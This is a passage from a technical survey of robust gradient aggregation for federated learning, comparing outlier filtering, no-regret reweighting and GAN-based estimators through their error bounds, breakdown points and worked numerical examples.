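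The filter's error can be smaller than √ε under stronger assumptions about the honest gradients. Suppose that they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations in any direction are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, and that the server has their covariance. It can then rescale the gradients so that their variance is 1 in every direction. For this case, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error of order ε√log(1/ε), given on the order of d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02 instead of 0.1.

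The algorithm described above does not achieve this rate, even on Gaussian data, because its threshold never falls below 2σ², however small ε is. If ε = 0.01 and all the corrupted workers send the same gradient, 5σ from the honest mean, the variance in that direction is about 1.24σ², well below the threshold of 2.06σ². The filter stops at once and returns a mean that is off by 0.05σ.

The sub-Gaussian version of the filter searches for a distance from the mean beyond which there are clearly more gradients than the honest distribution allows, and removes everything further out. Such a distance always exists if the corrupted workers have raised the variance noticeably. For example, fewer than one in a million Gaussian gradients lie more than 5σ from the mean along a given direction, so if one in a hundred does, nearly all of those must be false. Lowering the variance threshold to just above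 σ² would not help, because honest workers contribute most of the variance at that level and most of the weight removed would be theirs.

The covariance matrix that this version needs has d² entries, so a server that averages gradients will rarely know it.

### Choosing the threshold

Even the basic filter requires the server to know σ² and an upper bound on ε, because the threshold depends on both. The variance is harder to obtain. According to Lee and colleagues, the usual practice is to measure it on a separate set of clean gradients and set the threshold to between 4.5 and 9 times that value. The server would first have to run the training once without an attacker to get clean gradients for every round.

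If the threshold is too low, the filter keeps running after it has removed the corrupted workers. Suppose the threshold for the ten gradients is 0.5, the true variance of the honest gradients. The first step removes the corrupted pair as before, but the largest variance is now 0.512, slightly above the threshold, so the server takes another step. The direction of largest variance is horizontal, and the four workers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) share the largest score, so this step removes all four. This raises the largest variance to 0.99. The third step removes the workers at (0, −1), leaving only the two copies of (0, 1). Their variance is zero, so the filter stops and returns (0, 1). The error is 1, almost as large as that of the plain average.

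A threshold that is too high lets corrupted gradients through. Against the pair at (0, 6), any threshold between 0.52 and 6.15 gives the same good result, and anything above 6.16 leaves the plain average unchanged. But an attacker who knows that the threshold is ξ = 2.22 can have the pair send (0, 3.3) instead. The largest variance is then 2.14, so the filter accepts all ten gradients and the error is 0.66, more than ten times the error under the attack at (0, 6). This is still within the guarantee, which allows an error of 1.15 here.

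If the server sets the threshold ten times too high, the pair can move out to (0, 11.6) and the error grows to 2.3. In general, the part of the error bound that depends on the threshold is proportional to the threshold's square root, so overestimating the honest variance by a factor of 100 makes that part ten times as large. Lee and colleagues mention a published attack, HiDRA, that works this way, placing its gradients just below the threshold.

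An overestimate therefore seems safer, because it reduces accuracy gradually, whereas an underestimate can make the filter remove most of the honest workers. But a very cautious threshold makes the filter useless. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases because many of its steps were too conservative, so they tuned the cutoffs empirically. In their tests on synthetic data with up to hundreds of dimensions, the tuned filter's error was almost the same as the sampling error alone, while the errors of all earlier methods grew with the dimension. However, the false points in these tests came from fixed noise distributions, so the results provide little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows the cutoff.

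## No-regret reweighting: many small corrections under a weight cap

The filter takes large steps, each removing all the weight from at least one worker. No-regret reweighting uses the same outlier scores but changes the weights only slightly at each step, then enforces the weight cap of 1/((1 − ε)m). Hopkins and colleagues, and independently Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, developed this approach in 2020. The proof comes mostly from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose consequences become known only afterwards.

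### Regret

In the standard online-learning problem, a learner spreads a total weight of 1 over m options in each of T rounds. The learner then sees each option's loss and incurs the weighted average of the losses. Let qₜ be the weighting in round t, let sₜ be the list of losses, and write ⟨q, s⟩ for the weighted average q₁s₁ + … + qₘsₘ. The average regret relative to a fixed weighting p is the learner's extra loss per round compared with using p throughout, which is the average of ⟨qₜ, sₜ⟩ − ⟨p, sₜ⟩ over all rounds. A method has no regret if this average shrinks to zero or below as T grows, even when an adversary picks the losses after seeing the weights.

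The multiplicative-weights update is a simple method of this kind. The learner starts with equal weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of option i by 1 − ηsᵢ/ρ, where sᵢ is the option's loss and ρ is an upper bound on every loss, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The step constant η is at most 1/2, so no weight falls by more than half before rescaling.

The analysis tracks how far the learner's weighting is from p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

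KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₘ log(pₘ/qₘ).

It is zero when the two weightings are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives no weight to an option that has weight in p. The regret bound follows in three steps.

1. One update changes KL(p‖qₜ) by two amounts. The multiplications add the average of −log(1 − ηsᵢ/ρ) under p, and the rescaling adds log(1 − η⟨qₜ, sₜ⟩/ρ), which is negative.
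2. For x between 0 and 1/2, −log(1 − x) is at most x + x², and log(1 − x) is at most −x. The total change is therefore at most (η/ρ) · ((1 + η)⟨p, sₜ⟩ − ⟨qₜ, sₜ⟩).
3. The divergence starts at KL(p‖q₁) and cannot fall below zero. Adding up the changes over T rounds and rearranging gives

average of ⟨qₜ, sₜ⟩ ≤ (1 + η) · average of ⟨p, sₜ⟩ + ρ · KL(p‖q₁)/(ηT).

The last term vanishes as T grows. The factor 1 + η remains, but the learner can bring it close to 1 by taking smaller steps over more rounds.

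### The algorithm

In robust averaging, the options are the workers and the losses are their outlier scores. The server generates the losses itself, since the scores depend on its current weights. As in the description of the filter, each worker holds one data point, and σ² also bounds the variance of the honest gradients the server receives.

1. Remove any gradient that lies extremely far from most of the others, and give the remaining workers equal weights.
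2. As in the filter, compute the direction v of largest variance, the variance λ along it, and the outlier scores sᵢ.
3. Multiply each weight by 1 − ηsᵢ/ρ.
4. Among all weightings that respect the cap, choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the result, and return to the second step.

The fourth step, a projection, is easy to compute. The server multiplies all the weights by a common factor and reduces any that exceed the cap to the cap, choosing the factor so that the weights sum to 1. This projection never increases the divergence from a weighting that respects the cap. The honest weighting splits the weight equally among the honest workers, which gives each of them exactly the cap, so the regret bound still holds for it.

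Hopkins and colleagues run the loop for a fixed number of rounds and return the weighted mean from the round with the smallest λ. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt instead stop as soon as λ falls below a threshold.

### Why some round has a small variance

The regret bound holds for the honest weighting p, even though p is unknown. In each round, the average score under the server's own weights is λ, the largest directional variance. The average score under p is the variance of the honest gradients along v, which is at most σ², plus the squared gap along v between the honest mean and the server's mean.

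Both weightings respect the cap, so the small-variance argument limits this gap to (σ + √λ)√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). For ε = 0.1, the squared gap is at most (σ + √λ)²/8, which is no more than 0.25σ² + 0.25λ. With η = 1/2, the regret bound becomes

average of λ ≤ 1.5 · (1.25σ² + 0.25 · average of λ) + remainder.

The average of λ appears on both sides, but its coefficient on the right is only 0.375. After enough rounds, the remainder is at most σ², and solving for the average gives a bound of 4.6σ². In at least one round, λ is no larger than this average, and the server can find that round because it has the value of λ for every round.

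The theorem of Hopkins and colleagues covers ε up to 1/10 and guarantees a variance within a factor of 60 of the best that any capped weighting can achieve. This factor is larger than 4.6 because their analysis is looser. They let the server use an approximate direction with only 7/8 of the largest variance, and their inequality for the distance between the means has larger constants. They also relax the cap to 1/((1 − 3ε)m), because pruning may remove some honest workers. At ε = 0.1, their constants give an error bound of about 12.5σ. The calculation above gives 1.1σ, assuming an exact direction and no pruned honest workers. The filter's bound is 0.91σ.

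The step constant matters more when the honest gradients are sub-Gaussian with known covariance. The server first rescales these gradients to have variance 1 in every direction. Setting η = 1/2 would then increase their contribution to the bound by half, which would hide all but the largest attacks. Hopkins and colleagues therefore set η = ε and find the direction more precisely. The largest variance then falls to 1 plus a term of order ε log(1/ε), and the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), as for the sub-Gaussian filter.

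### Pruning and the number of rounds

The update needs a bound ρ on every score in every round, because a score above 2ρ would make a weight negative when η = 1/2. The squared distance between the two most distant gradients is a safe choice, but a corrupted worker can make this distance arbitrarily large, and a large ρ makes every step small.

Suppose one of the two corrupted workers in the ten-gradient example stays at (0, 6) and the other sends (0, 600). Then ρ is 601², about 361,000. The gradient at (0, 600) loses nearly half its weight in each of the first few rounds and soon has little influence. But the gradient at (0, 6) has a score of only about 30, so it loses roughly 0.004% of its weight per round. The server would need around 20,000 rounds to bring the largest variance below 2.22. Pruning prevents this delay by removing the distant gradient before the first round.

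Pruning can be crude, because it only needs to remove gradients at distances that honest ones rarely reach. The total variance of the honest gradients is at most dσ², so at most a fraction ε of them lie further than σ√(d/ε) from their mean. Hopkins and colleagues keep the gradients inside a ball of four times this radius. Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead drop a worker if its distance to more than 2εm others exceeds a limit that grows like √(d log m), and note that any heuristic that controls the largest distance will work. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, σ√(d/ε) is 316σ, so pruning does not remove the attack at a distance of 100σ.

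After pruning, ρ is of order dσ²/ε. The divergence between the honest weighting and equal weights is log(1/(1 − ε)), which is about ε. The remainder in the regret bound is therefore of order dσ²/T, so the server needs a number of rounds proportional to d to reduce it to σ².

With the constants that Hopkins and colleagues give, no-regret reweighting needs at most 160d rounds, or 1.6 million for d = 10,000. The filter needs at most 2εm steps in the worst case, or 20 for 100 workers and ε = 0.1, and this limit does not grow with the size of the model. Hopkins and colleagues also analyse a faster version of reweighting, by Dong, Hopkins and Li, that scores the gradients along many directions at once. Its number of rounds grows only with the logarithms of the dimension and the initial spread.

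### The ten gradients again

In the original ten-gradient example, with both corrupted workers at (0, 6), the two gradients farthest apart are (0, −1) and (0, 6), so ρ = 7² = 49. The weight cap is 0.125. Pruning removes no gradients because a ball of radius 8.9 contains all ten. The table uses η = 1/2 and the filter's threshold of 2.22.

| Updates | Total weight of the corrupted pair | Largest variance | Error |
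|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 6.16 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 5.31 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 4.43 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 3.57 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 2.80 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 2.16 | 0.34 |

The server stops after five updates with an error of 0.34, whereas the filter took one step and had an error of 0.06. The small updates lower the variance gradually, so the server stops when the variance is just below the threshold and the corrupted pair still has a quarter of its original weight. The filter's single step took the variance far below the threshold.

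The shared threshold makes the two runs comparable, but it is not the one in the theorem for no-regret reweighting. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt set that threshold to

((2η + 7)/(3(1 − (3 + η)ε)))² · σ²,

which is 39.5 here. The plain average has a variance of 6.16, so the server would accept it without a single update.

With more rounds, the error in this example falls to 0.05 after ten updates and then tends to zero. As the corrupted pair loses weight, the eight honest workers must carry nearly all of the total weight, and the cap of 1/8 forces their weights to be almost equal. The filter has no cap, so its honest weights stay slightly uneven. The cap also makes it safe to run too many rounds. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter deleted most of the honest workers and ended with an error of 1, whereas the capped method cannot discard more than a fraction ε of the total weight.

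This protection depends on knowing ε. If ε is set to 0.1 when two of the ten workers are corrupted, the cap is 1/9. The eight honest workers can then hold at most 8/9 of the weight, which leaves at least 1/9 for the corrupted pair. Even with all the honest workers at the cap, the error is 0.67, and it grows in proportion as the pair moves further out, until pruning removes them. Overestimating ε is less dangerous, although it lets the server discard more honest workers.

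### Stationary points and the breakdown point

The largest directional variance is not convex in the weights, so the server could get stuck at a poor solution. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt worked out when this can happen by studying stationary points, which are weightings where no small change allowed by the cap lowers the largest variance to first order.

At a stationary point, there is a direction of largest variance along which the server's average score is no higher than the honest weighting's. This is the regret inequality with no remainder and no factor 1 + η. Writing x for √λ/σ and κ for ε/(1 − 2ε), the argument from before gives

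x² ≤ 1 + κ(1 + x)².

Moving the 1 to the left and dividing both sides by 1 + x leaves x − 1 ≤ κ(1 + x). For κ below 1, x is at most (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which equals (1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε). When ε is below 1/3, every stationary point therefore has a largest variance of at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))²σ². Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt show that this constant is exact.

A small example shows why the bound becomes infinite at ε = 1/3. Nine workers each send one number. Three honest workers send 0, three honest workers send 1, and three corrupted workers send 101. Suppose the server has split its weight equally between the workers at 1 and those at 101. Its mean is 51, and the workers in both groups have a score of 50² = 2,500. The workers at 0 have a score of 51² = 2,601, so giving them a little weight would raise the variance. The server is therefore at a local minimum with a variance of 2,500, while the honest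 gradients have a variance of 0.25. The attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by moving the corrupted group further away.

A server that starts with equal weights does not end up at that stationary point. Its first mean is 34, and the three groups have scores of 1,156, 1,089 and 4,489, so the corrupted group loses weight fastest. The bound of 1/3 therefore limits only guarantees that cover every stationary point, and a server with a good starting point may tolerate more corruption. For no-regret reweighting, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt prove a breakdown point of 1/(3 + η), which approaches 1/3 as the steps get smaller. They believe that a better analysis would give 1/2 when the server starts with equal weights, but they do not prove it.

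| Corrupted fraction ε | Variance bound at any stationary point | No-regret threshold for tiny steps | Filter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04σ² | 5.8σ² | 2.06σ² |
| 0.1 | 1.65σ² | 11.1σ² | 2.81σ² |
| 0.2 | 4σ² | 34σ² | 4.44σ² |
| 0.3 | 49σ² | 544σ² | 8.75σ² |
| 0.4 | none | none | 30σ² |

A server that reached a stationary point would have a better guarantee than the filter for ε up to about 0.2. The theorem for the no-regret algorithm gives a much weaker guarantee, with a larger threshold than the filter's at every ε.

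Hopkins and colleagues reach a breakdown point of 1/2 with a variant that measures outlier scores from the median of the gradients' positions along v instead of from their weighted mean. Corrupted workers can drag the mean away from the honest gradients, which raises the honest scores. They have much less influence on the median, which stays within σ/√(1/2 − ε) of the honest mean along v because honest workers are in the majority. In the ten-gradient example, the vertical median is 0. The four workers at (0, 1) and (0, −1) all score 1 and the corrupted pair scores 36, so one step removes the pair and leaves the honest weights symmetric, with an error of exactly 0. But this variant takes the filter's full steps and has no cap, so it doesn't show whether small capped steps also reach 1/2.

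The 2022 paper on federated learning by Zhu, Wang and colleagues gives inconsistent breakdown points for the no-regret rule. Its main theorem on training divides the error by 1 − 3ε, and its comparison table lists a breakdown point of 1/3. But the corruption term has 1 − (6 + 2η)ε in the theorem for a single average, and 1 − 6ε in the theorem for workers that train locally for several steps. Those two bounds diverge at or just below ε = 1/6, so at ε = 0.2 only the main theorem gives a finite error bound.

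The constant 1 − (6 + 2η)ε is the 1 − (3 + η)ε of Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt with ε doubled. The later paper does not explain the difference, but a possible reason is that its attacker may delete honest gradients as well as add false ones. For small ε, the corruption and sampling terms are each of the same order as the filter's.

### The filter as a no-regret method

The filter's update is also a multiplicative-weights update, but with step 1/s_max instead of the fixed step η/ρ, where s_max is the largest current score. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 is also a KL projection, onto the set of all weightings instead of the capped ones. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt present the two algorithms side by side in this form.

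The filter needs no pruning because its step adapts to the scores. A decoy at (0, 600) makes the first step small for every other point, but it loses all its weight in that step, so it cannot slow the next one.

Both methods move the server's weights towards the honest weighting without using it as an input. In the ten-gradient example, the KL divergence of the server's weights from the honest weighting starts at 0.223. Five small updates reduce it to 0.054, and the filter's single step reduces it to 0.004.

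The standard regret bound requires η to be at most 1/2, so it does not cover the filter's full step, which corresponds to η = 1. With a full step, if an honest worker has the largest score, it loses all its weight and the divergence becomes infinite. The proof for the filter avoids this by counting how much weight each group loses. If the server takes half the filter's step, the regret calculation applies directly, and every step reduces the divergence as long as λ is more than 1.5 times the average honest score.

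The server can also update the weights without multiplying. Hopkins and colleagues analyse a version that subtracts a multiple of the score from each weight and then moves to the nearest capped weighting in Euclidean distance. This is gradient descent, and they show that it takes the same path as an algorithm that Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi had analysed with more complicated tools. Gradient descent also achieves an error of order σ√ε, but its guarantee requires order md²/ε² rounds instead of order d.

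The methods differ more clearly in which starting weights they allow. The filter needs equal weights at the start, but Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt state the capped method's guarantee for any starting weights, within its smaller range of ε. The regret bound also requires every honest worker to start with nonzero weight, and the less weight an honest worker starts with, the more rounds the server may need.

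## GAN-based estimation: fitting a clean distribution that a discriminator cannot tell from the data

Filtering and no-regret reweighting give each worker a weight and return the weighted mean of the received gradients. In GAN-based estimation, the server instead looks for a probability distribution with small variance that resembles the received gradients as closely as possible, and returns the mean of that distribution. The idea goes back to Tukey's median.

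### Tukey's median

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the gradients in any half-space whose boundary passes through that point, counting gradients on the boundary. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, which has at least half of the data on either side.

In the ten-gradient example, every point on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) has the greatest depth, 4/10. The segment's midpoint has an error of 0.5. Moving the corrupted pair from (0, 6) to (0, 60) does not change the segment.

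The advantage over the coordinate-wise median appears in high dimension. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, a tenth of the workers might all send the same far-out vector. With enough workers, the deepest points then form a segment from the honest mean to a point 0.28σ away, and its length is the same in any dimension above one. The coordinate-wise median was off by 14σ under such an attack.

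For Gaussian gradients with variance 1 in every direction, Tukey's median has an error of order ε + √(d/m), and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* that even approximate algorithms for computing Tukey's median take time that grows exponentially with d.

### Total variation distance

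The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set:

TV(P, Q) = maximum over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction ε of the gradients comes from an arbitrary distribution H and the rest from the honest distribution P, so the gradients overall follow Q = (1 − ε)P + εH. Then Q(A) − P(A) = ε(H(A) − P(A)) for every set A. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the distance between P and Q is at most ε. The same bound holds for an attacker who inspects the gradients first, because replacing εm of the m gradients changes the share in any set by at most ε.

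Total variation distance does not depend on the size of the false gradients. In the ten-gradient example, the distance between the eight honest gradients and all ten is 0.2 whether the two corrupted gradients are at (0, 6) or (0, 60), but the error of the plain average grows from 1.2 to 12.

Suppose the server has unlimited data and knows that the honest gradients are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. It can estimate their mean by choosing the Gaussian of this kind that is closest in total variation to the distribution it received. The honest Gaussian is within ε of the received distribution, so the chosen one must be too, and the two Gaussians are within 2ε of each other. If their means are a distance s apart, their total variation distance is 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ε = 0.1, s is therefore at most 0.51, however many parameters there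 are.

With finite data, this estimator fails. The set of the m received gradients has probability 1 under the empirical distribution but probability 0 under any Gaussian, so every candidate is at distance 1 from the data and the server has no basis for choosing among them. The server therefore has to compare the distributions on a smaller collection of sets.

### From half-spaces to discriminators

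Gao and colleagues showed that one natural choice of sets leads back to Tukey's median. The sets come from comparing a candidate Gaussian with mean η to a second Gaussian with a nearby mean η′. The second has the higher density at exactly the points closer to η′ than to η, which form a half-space. As η′ approaches η, the boundary of this half-space approaches η, and in the limit the candidate gives the half-space a probability of exactly 1/2. If the server checks only these limiting half-spaces, it picks the η that minimizes the largest excess over 1/2 in the share of received gradients any of them contains. When one half-space contains a large share of the gradients, the opposite one contains few, so the chosen η is the deepest point.

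Tukey's median thus minimises a restricted version of the total variation distance, and a GAN does something very similar. Its generator turns random noise into artificial samples. Training adjusts the discriminator to give real samples higher values than artificial ones, and adjusts the generator to narrow this gap. To estimate a Gaussian mean, the generator only has to add a vector η to standard Gaussian noise, and η is the estimate.

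The simplest discriminator is S(w · g + b), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For very large w, the discriminator is almost exactly 1 on one half-space and 0 on the other. Its output changes smoothly with w and b, so gradient descent can adjust them. This would not work with the share of gradients in a half-space, which changes only in jumps.

Whether the estimate is robust can depend on the discriminator's structure. Gao and colleagues tested the original form of GAN, which they call JS-GAN because it is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. They drew 80% of the points from a Gaussian with mean 1 and 20% from a Gaussian with mean t. With the simplest discriminator, the estimate followed the plain average of all the points and grew without limit as t increased. They proved that this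 discriminator, at its optimum, detects a difference between two distributions only if their means differ, so the plain average already counts as a perfect fit. When the discriminator had one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the estimate stayed close to 1. Its error was largest for moderate t and shrank again when t was large.

### The estimator for gradients

For gradients the server cannot assume a Gaussian distribution. Zhu, Wang and colleagues use an estimator that requires only a bound on the largest directional variance. As before, we let each worker hold one data point. The discriminator is a network with one hidden layer of k units:

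D(g) = S(w₁S(v₁ · g + t₁) + … + w_k S(v_k · g + t_k)).

The absolute values of w₁, …, w_k sum to at most 1, each vector v_j has length at most 1, and each number t_j can take any value. For a candidate distribution q, let A(q) be the largest difference, over all such networks D, between the average of D under q and its average over the received gradients. The server chooses the q with the smallest A(q) among distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, and returns the mean of that distribution.

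(Some federated-learning defences from 2025 use a GAN for another purpose, producing synthetic test data on which the server checks each worker's update.)

The sigmoid activation limits the influence of each corrupted worker. The sum inside the outer sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, so D(g) lies between 0.27 and 0.73 for a gradient of any length. A fraction ε of corrupted workers can therefore change the average of D by at most 0.46ε. In the ten-gradient example, the distribution of the eight honest gradients is one of the candidates, and for any network, the average of D under this distribution differs from its average over the data by at most 0.092.

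The variance constraint keeps the server from also fitting the corruption. Without it, the server could fit the received gradients exactly, with a gap of zero, and would return their plain average. The constraint rules out this fit because the ten gradients have a variance of 6.16 in the vertical direction, above the limit of 0.5.

The bound on the weights w_j prevents overfitting. Without it, a large network could memorise the received gradients and distinguish them from any candidate, including the true honest distribution. With the bound, honest data alone produce a gap of order √(d/m), even if the hidden layer is very wide.

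The bound on the vectors v_j limits how sharply a hidden unit can switch between 0 and 1, so the scale of the gradients matters. Suppose σ = 0.01 and a tenth of the workers send a gradient at distance 0.5, or 50σ. A sigmoid with ‖v_j‖ ≤ 1 is almost a straight line over that range, so the network compares little more than the means, and the estimate is off by about 0.05, or 5σ, as with the plain average. If the server first divides all gradients by σ, the false ones lie 50 units away, where the sigmoid is flat. Zhu, Wang and colleagues state their error bound as a multiple of σ but do not include this rescaling in the algorithm. The theorem behind the bound, from *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022), assumes gradients on a unit scale.

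### Why a small gap means a small error

The proof by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan uses the fact that the sigmoid S is the distribution function of the logistic distribution. The average of S(v · g + t) is therefore the probability that v · g + t exceeds a random logistic number Z. In other words, a sigmoid unit measures how often the gradients fall in a half-space after noise has shifted their positions. With σ = 1, the argument has four steps.

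1. The honest distribution satisfies the variance constraint, so it is one of the candidates. Its gap to the data is at most of order ε + √(d/m), the first part from corruption and the second from sampling. The chosen distribution q has no larger gap.
2. By the triangle inequality, no discriminator can find a gap of more than about twice this size between q and the honest distribution. Call this quantity ε̃. It plays the part of a corrupted fraction.
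3. Along any direction, the blurred versions of the two distributions then have nearly the same half-space probabilities. Take the distribution with the higher mean and delete a fraction of order ε̃ from its upper end, then delete the same fraction from the lower end of the other. Their means now change order, or at least meet.
4. Deleting a fraction ε̃ from a distribution with variance at most 1 moves its mean by at most √(ε̃/(1 − ε̃)), by the small-variance argument used for filtering. The original means can therefore differ by only about twice that, plus a term of order ε̃ log(1/ε̃) for the blurring.

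The outer sigmoid changes the shape of the noise, but the same argument applies. Deeper networks with bounded outputs also work. The guarantee improves if the server can restrict the candidates further. For example, if the honest gradients are sub-Gaussian and the server considers only sub-Gaussian candidates, step 4 gives an error of order ε̃ log(1/ε̃) instead of √ε̃.

### Guarantees for Gaussian gradients and for bounded variance

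The best guarantee is for Gaussian data, where Gao and colleagues proved that a JS-GAN with one hidden layer has an error of order ε + √(d/m), the same as Tukey's median. The filter for Gaussian-like gradients has a corruption term larger by a factor of √log(1/ε). A version of the GAN that also fits the covariance keeps its rate when the covariance is unknown but bounded. It also works for distributions such as the multivariate Cauchy, which has a centre but no mean. These theorems use Huber's contamination model, in which the attacker cannot inspect or remove honest gradients.

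If only the variance has a bound, the error is of order √ε̃, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most a constant times

σ · √(ε + √(d/m) + √(log(1/δ)/m)).

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan call this bound optimal in its dependence on ε but not on d and m. The square root also applies to the sampling error because the network's sampling gap of √(d/m) in step 2 has the same effect as additional corrupted workers. Without corruption, the bound is of order (d/m)^(1/4), whereas the plain average achieves √(d/m).

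The federated learning paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues states this bound inconsistently. Without the terms in δ, the bound in its theorem for a single average is σ(√ε + √(d/m)), and its main theorem also has separate roots. But a step in the main theorem's proof has the nested form σ√(ε + √(d/m)), and the paper attributes the GAN's weaker rate to a factor of (d/m)^(1/4), which only the nested form produces. For the single average, the paper gives no proof and cites the 2022 result, which has the nested root, so only the nested form has a proof. Neither paper shows that the estimator's error can be as large as the nested bound, so a sharper analysis might still establish the separate form.

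The difference matters most when few workers are corrupted. The table leaves out constants and assumes 100 workers per parameter, so √(d/m) = 0.1.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Separate roots (no proof) | Nested root (proved) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.01 | 0.20σ | 0.33σ |
| 0.1 | 0.42σ | 0.45σ |
| 0.2 | 0.55σ | 0.55σ |

Adding workers also helps less under the nested form. Cutting the sampling part of the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many workers, compared with 100 times as many under the separate form. With 10,000 parameters and a million workers, the GAN's sampling part is 0.32σ, about the same as the filter's 0.35σ. With 100 million workers, the GAN's falls to 0.1σ and the filter's to 0.035σ.

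The theorems require ε + √(d/m) to be below a small constant, so they give no guarantee unless the server has many more workers than parameters. For 100 workers and 10,000 parameters, the filter's bound was large but finite, while the GAN estimator has no error bound. The constant also limits the corrupted fraction. Nobody has worked out its value, so the GAN estimator's breakdown point is unknown.

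### The choice of GAN

A GAN can measure the difference between distributions in many ways, some of which bring back the factor of √d. In *On Minimax Optimality of GANs for Robust Mean Estimation*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2020) compared several GANs for Gaussian data in Huber's model. An f-GAN uses an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler. The paper proves that f-GANs reach the optimal order ε + √(d/m) under mild conditions, provided the discriminator is a suitably bounded sigmoid network.

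The kernel version, MMD-GAN, has worst-case error of order ε√d even with unlimited data. Its discriminators are combinations of Gaussian-shaped bumps, and Wu and colleagues found that a bump width of about √d works best. With bumps that wide, shifting a standard Gaussian by a distance s changes the measured gap by only about 0.6s/√d, or 0.006 for s = 1 and d = 10,000. With a sigmoid unit pointing along the shift, the change for s = 1 is about 0.2 in any dimension. Since corrupted workers can produce a gap of order ε, a shift of order ε√d can go undetected under MMD-GAN. The most damaging false gradients lie about √d from the honest mean, as far away as a typical honest gradient, while much more distant ones do little harm.

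The Wasserstein GAN has the opposite weakness. Its discriminators may be any functions whose slope is at most 1, so their values are unbounded and a distant false gradient can have a large effect. Wu and colleagues proved that the estimator's error is still of order ε in one dimension when all false points coincide. In higher dimensions they have only simulations, in which the error grew in proportion to √d. They suspect that the unbounded discriminators cause this growth. The kernel version shows that bounding the discriminators is not enough, because they must also react strongly to a shift in a single direction.

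Even among the f-GANs, theoretically optimal estimators did not always perform well. Wu and colleagues drew 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, 20% of them from a false Gaussian at varying distances, and trained each GAN by gradient steps. The column for the plain average is a calculation from this set-up.

| Distance of the false group | Plain average | JS-GAN | Kullback–Leibler GAN | Total variation GAN | Filter |
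|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.07 | 2.04 | 7.39 | 0.15 |

At distance 2, every method did about as badly as the plain average. At larger distances, the JS-GAN was more accurate than the filter, while the total variation GAN was worse than the plain average. But the filter did better than the JS-GAN when Gao and colleagues reduced the corrupted fraction to 5% with the false group at distance 5, with an error of 0.05 compared to 0.14. In both sets of tests the false points came from fixed distributions, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the discriminator.

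An assumption in the proofs explains part of the discrepancy between theory and simulation. For f-GANs, the theorem limits the sum of the output weights to the order of ε + √(d/m). With weights this small, all f-GAN objectives are nearly proportional to the same difference of averages, so unsurprisingly they share one rate. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) makes a related criticism of a follow-up paper by Gao, Yao and Zhu on estimating covariance, pointing out that minimising the exact Kullback–Leibler divergence amounts to maximum likelihood, which is not robust.

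The limit also weakens a practical claim for GANs. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the server does not need to know the corrupted fraction ε, which most filters require. Their training procedure does not use ε, but the limit in their JS-GAN theorem depends on it. They consider the limit a technical requirement and found that the JS-GAN performed well without it.

### The exact solution and the trained network

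All these guarantees apply to the exact solution of a min-max problem, the candidate with the smallest maximum gap. Training alternates between gradient steps for the discriminator and the generator, and it may not reach that solution.

Gao and colleagues traced one such failure. They drew 80% of the points from a Gaussian with mean 1 and 20% from a Gaussian with mean 10, then trained a total variation GAN with the simplest discriminator, S(wx + b). Training started with the candidate distribution's mean, η, at the correct value of 1. There the best discriminator has w > 0, because the data contain more high values than the candidate distribution, so the generator raises η. By the time η reaches 5, most of the data lie below the candidate's mean, and the best discriminator has w < 0, which would push η back down. But w would have to pass through zero, where the discriminator cannot separate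 the data from the candidate at all, and gradient steps do not take it through that worse state. So w stays positive and η keeps rising.

The same thing happened in 100 dimensions. With a fifth of the points in a false group at distance 50, the trained total variation GAN had an average error of 10.6, slightly more than the plain average's 10, while the JS-GAN's error was 0.06. Yet Gao and colleagues had proved that the exact solution for the total variation GAN has the optimal rate.

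A server that uses a filter can check the result by computing the largest directional variance of the weighted gradients and comparing it with the threshold. To check a GAN's result, the server would have to know the largest gap that any discriminator could find. Maximising over the weights of a neural network is a non-convex problem, so a small gap may only mean that training has produced a poor discriminator. As a heuristic to reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues train several estimates with different settings. They then fix each estimate, train its discriminator for about ten more passes over the data, and keep the estimate with the smallest remaining gap.

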